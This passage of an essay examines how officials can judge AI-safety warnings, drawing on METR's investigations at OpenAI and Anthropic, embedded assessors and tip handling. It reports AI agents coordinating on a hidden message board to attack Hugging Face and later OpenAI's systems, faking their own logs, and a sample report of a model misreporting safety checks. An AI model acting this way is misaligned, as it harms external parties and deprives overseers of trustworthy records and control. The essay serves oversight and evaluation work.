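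He put most hope in track records. People who can't calculate when an eclipse will happen can still check an astronomer's prediction by looking up on the day. Nobody can build up a record of correctly predicting human extinction, but AI staff make many smaller predictions. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack now have a better record on that subject than the executives who overruled them, although one success is limited evidence. A tester could create a small record by telling an official, before anyone reruns a test, that the model will fail at least three of the next forty runs. The official could count the failures without understanding the test.

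Some philosophers object that laypeople need expertise even to use Goldman's signs, because only someone who knows the subject can tell a real rebuttal from a fluent evasion. This objection is serious for an official who must decide alone whether a model is dangerous. It matters less if the official uses the signs only to choose which warnings an expert should review, since the expert can then correct a poor first guess.

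### What METR could check inside two companies

METR's two largest investigations of 2026 give an idea of what experts can establish once a company gives them access. The details about Anthropic come from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR at length.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack | How far AI is speeding up the company's own research |
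| Time | Six days on site, over three visits in July and August | 12 August to 29 October |
| Evidence | About 1,300 agent transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine researchers | Test scores of unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews |
| Not available | The main model, and direct access to infrastructure data | Some items that Anthropic judged too sensitive |
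| Main finding | About 1,200 agents used a hidden message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack | Models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| Redactions | Nothing further that METR thought important, beyond those marked in the text | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR and Redwood had planned to stay at OpenAI for two days. They first worked with about 285 transcripts that the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted the gaps in their early drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much larger set. To check whether any transcripts were still missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.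 A regulator could use the same check on many kinds of AI records, since a company that hands over only favorable logs will have trouble matching them to a random sample from another source.

The researchers also mistook the term "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They made this mistake even though they were specialists and could ask OpenAI staff questions. A journalist with one leaked page would have had little chance of noticing it.

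The logs were not wholly reliable, because agents had worked out how to fake parts of them. An employee could therefore pass on, in good faith, a log that a model had altered. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print the word "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". About 7% of the transcripts contained something like this. The researchers found only small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler fakes.

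There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model missed a large amount of data for a draft chart and tended to accept the agents' view of what they were doing. METR did not catch it lying but was not confident that METR would have noticed. Even the independent account therefore depends partly on one of OpenAI's models, which is a good reason to trust the counts and quotations that people checked by hand more than the general impressions.

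Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 37-page report and the evaluators' 91-page report came out on the same day. The two do not count as separate confirmations, because OpenAI drew on the METR investigation for its own report, and METR neither saw that report in advance nor checked its claims.

METR had agreed to answer seven questions, none of which was whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigation therefore could not settle whether the two employees had been right about monitoring, which is what a member of Congress would most have wanted to know. It also left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. It said it had worried that a harsh report might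 discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its findings and deserves credit for admitting the pressure, but an evaluator that depends on companies' invitations is less free to criticise them than an inspector with a legal right of entry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

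### When the evidence stays secret

The Anthropic assessment is a clearer case of Goldman's problem, because the public has METR's conclusion but lacks most of the reasons for it. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that was not already public. METR could still say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret some of the data.

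Outsiders still have reasons to believe METR. Its team had not expected to find much acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so the researchers' expectations probably don't explain the result. They gave a wide range and said what might make the estimate too high. Part of the evidence is also public, since Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 times. METR's figure on the same measure was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer, unreleased models.

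McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. This is a fair reason to keep the details from competitors, but a much weaker one to keep them from a government official bound by confidentiality. The suggestion by thezvi that Congress should ask to see the full report and subpoena Anthropic is sensible.

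METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the public version. Without METR, they would probably have learned of it only if an employee had leaked the private one.

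The same assessment also gives reason not to take insiders' numbers at face value. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort and partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount. An engineer who told a newspaper that AI had sped up Anthropic's work twelvefold would have been honest, but the figure could have been six times too high.

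### Expert help before and after a report

An employee who is unsure what a result means can ask an expert before accusing anyone. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion, which accepts anonymous questions that contain no confidential information. AIWI works with the employee to find suitable independent experts and returns their answers through an encrypted tool. The employee does not have to take the matter further, but if still worried, they can ask AIWI to put them in touch with organisations that give legally privileged advice. The experts can join later where the law allows.

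This could spare an innocent colleague the kind of investigation that followed Lothar Gawlik's unchecked suspicion. But the expert knows only what is in the question. A tester can ask whether six failures in 46 runs would be worrying and what innocent explanations to look for, but she has to leave out the logs that the expert would need to tell whether those runs were valid. In a small field, a very precise question could also reveal who is asking. The service is best for learning what to check next, and a reassuring answer should not outweigh evidence in logs the expert has not seen.

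Assessors who work inside the company can look at the log. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees have, usually in the developer's offices. Banks already host inspectors in this way. In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In October METR published similar results from a comparable three-week exercise at OpenAI.

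Six METR staff now work inside Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, although it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs permission to publish. Because these arrangements differ so much, an employee choosing whom to tell should find out which tier the evaluator is in.

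Charnock, Williams and colleagues also set out who an assessor should report problems to. A senior employee responsible for safety reviews the findings first. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, particularly serious concerns that nobody has dealt with would go to a government body.

Suppose an engineer tells an embedded assessor that the monitoring system ignores agents launched by one team. The assessor can launch a harmless test agent the same day and see whether anything flags it. If the engineer is wrong, the assessor can drop the matter without anyone having been accused. If she is right, the assessor can report the failure using the test as evidence and never mention her. Her colleagues would have little reason to suspect a tip if the assessor already tests such systems regularly.

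This only works if the assessor may talk to the engineer without telling management, which OpenAI's rules restrict. Following the steps in order can also use up the time before a launch, so the assessor should be able to skip to the board when a release is days away. Leaving the government step for later also seems wrong, because without it the sequence ends with a board that may already have approved the decision in question. A frustrated engineer would then have to go to the authority alone, with weaker evidence than the assessor has.

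Companies have reasons to be careful about which outsiders they give access to. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target. Working on the company's premises and equipment reduces this danger, because the secrets don't have to leave. A harder problem is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors. Even without censoring any reports, a developer could gradually stop inviting assessors whose findings it dislikes.

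### Whether regulators can read a tip

Officials can compel evidence, but that helps only if they can interpret it. METR and Redwood spent up to 18 researcher-days on site investigating one incident, plus the time it took to write it up. Three people like those who receive reports at the EU's AI Office, each working 220 days a year, could carry out about 36 such investigations a year if they did nothing else. The computing alone for those investigations would cost more than $14 million at METR's rate.

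Most tips would need little technical expertise to judge. A lawyer who knows nothing about AI can order a company to produce the full log of a test and count the runs that the published report left out. A specialist is needed to judge whether an agent deceived its developer, or whether a safeguard that failed in testing would fail in use. Regulators can probably handle claims about missing records, skipped tests and false statements with their existing staff, but will need help with claims about what a model's behaviour means. They will also need someone to sort incoming tips, because two people sent the SEC about 12,000 of its tips in a single year.

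Some governments already employ such specialists. Charnock and colleagues describe how the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested non-public safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI and found ways around them. But the people who can test a model tend to work in different offices from the people who receive tips. An attorney general could arrange in advance to borrow a few cleared experts at short notice, with a rule that none of them has recently worked for the company concerned or holds its shares. The field is so small that this rule will exclude many of the best candidates, so the attorney general may sometimes have to accept an expert with a declared interest and ask a second one to check the work.

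### What a careful reporter should supply

Employees can make a warning much easier to judge by separating what they observed from what they conclude. "The model is deceiving us" gives an official nothing to investigate. The same concern might read:

> On 3 November the model stated in 7 of 50 runs that it had carried out the safety checks. The command log contains no such checks for those runs. I conclude that the model misreported its work. A logging fault could also explain the missing entries, but in the two runs I examined closely, the log recorded other commands from the same minutes.

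An official can ask for the fifty runs, and an expert can test the alternative explanation. The company can also answer the specific claim, which is fairer to the people who ran the test.

The report should include the test conditions: the model's version, its instructions and tools, which safeguards were on, how many runs there were, and whether the task was possible at all. It should also say whether the employee saw the result or heard about it from a colleague. Employees should say how confident they are and what would change their minds. An expert who finds a weakness they didn't mention will start to question the rest of the report, so they should admit doubts even though doing so may feel like weakening the case.

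An employee can usually leave hazardous detail, such as a working prompt, out of a warning if they tell the official where the company stores the record and how soon the company will delete it. They can also leave out the names of colleagues who had no part in the decision.

The kind of evidence should also affect whom the employee tells. If a fault is in a public product and anyone can safely reproduce it, as with Jones's pictures, a journalist can check the claim without relying on the source. That makes going to the press easier to defend once the company and the regulator have failed to act. A result that experts might read in opposite ways should go to an independent expert first. A newspaper would probably quote one specialist who was alarmed and another who was not, without helping readers judge who was right.

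The best recipient for a claim about an unreleased model is someone who can examine the model or its records, either an embedded assessor with real independence or an authority with the power to demand them. A reporter can examine neither, and would have to ask readers to trust an anonymous source about a system they cannot see. But if the developer refuses the assessor access or the authority does nothing, a journalist can confirm this, and the employee can disclose it without revealing how the model works.
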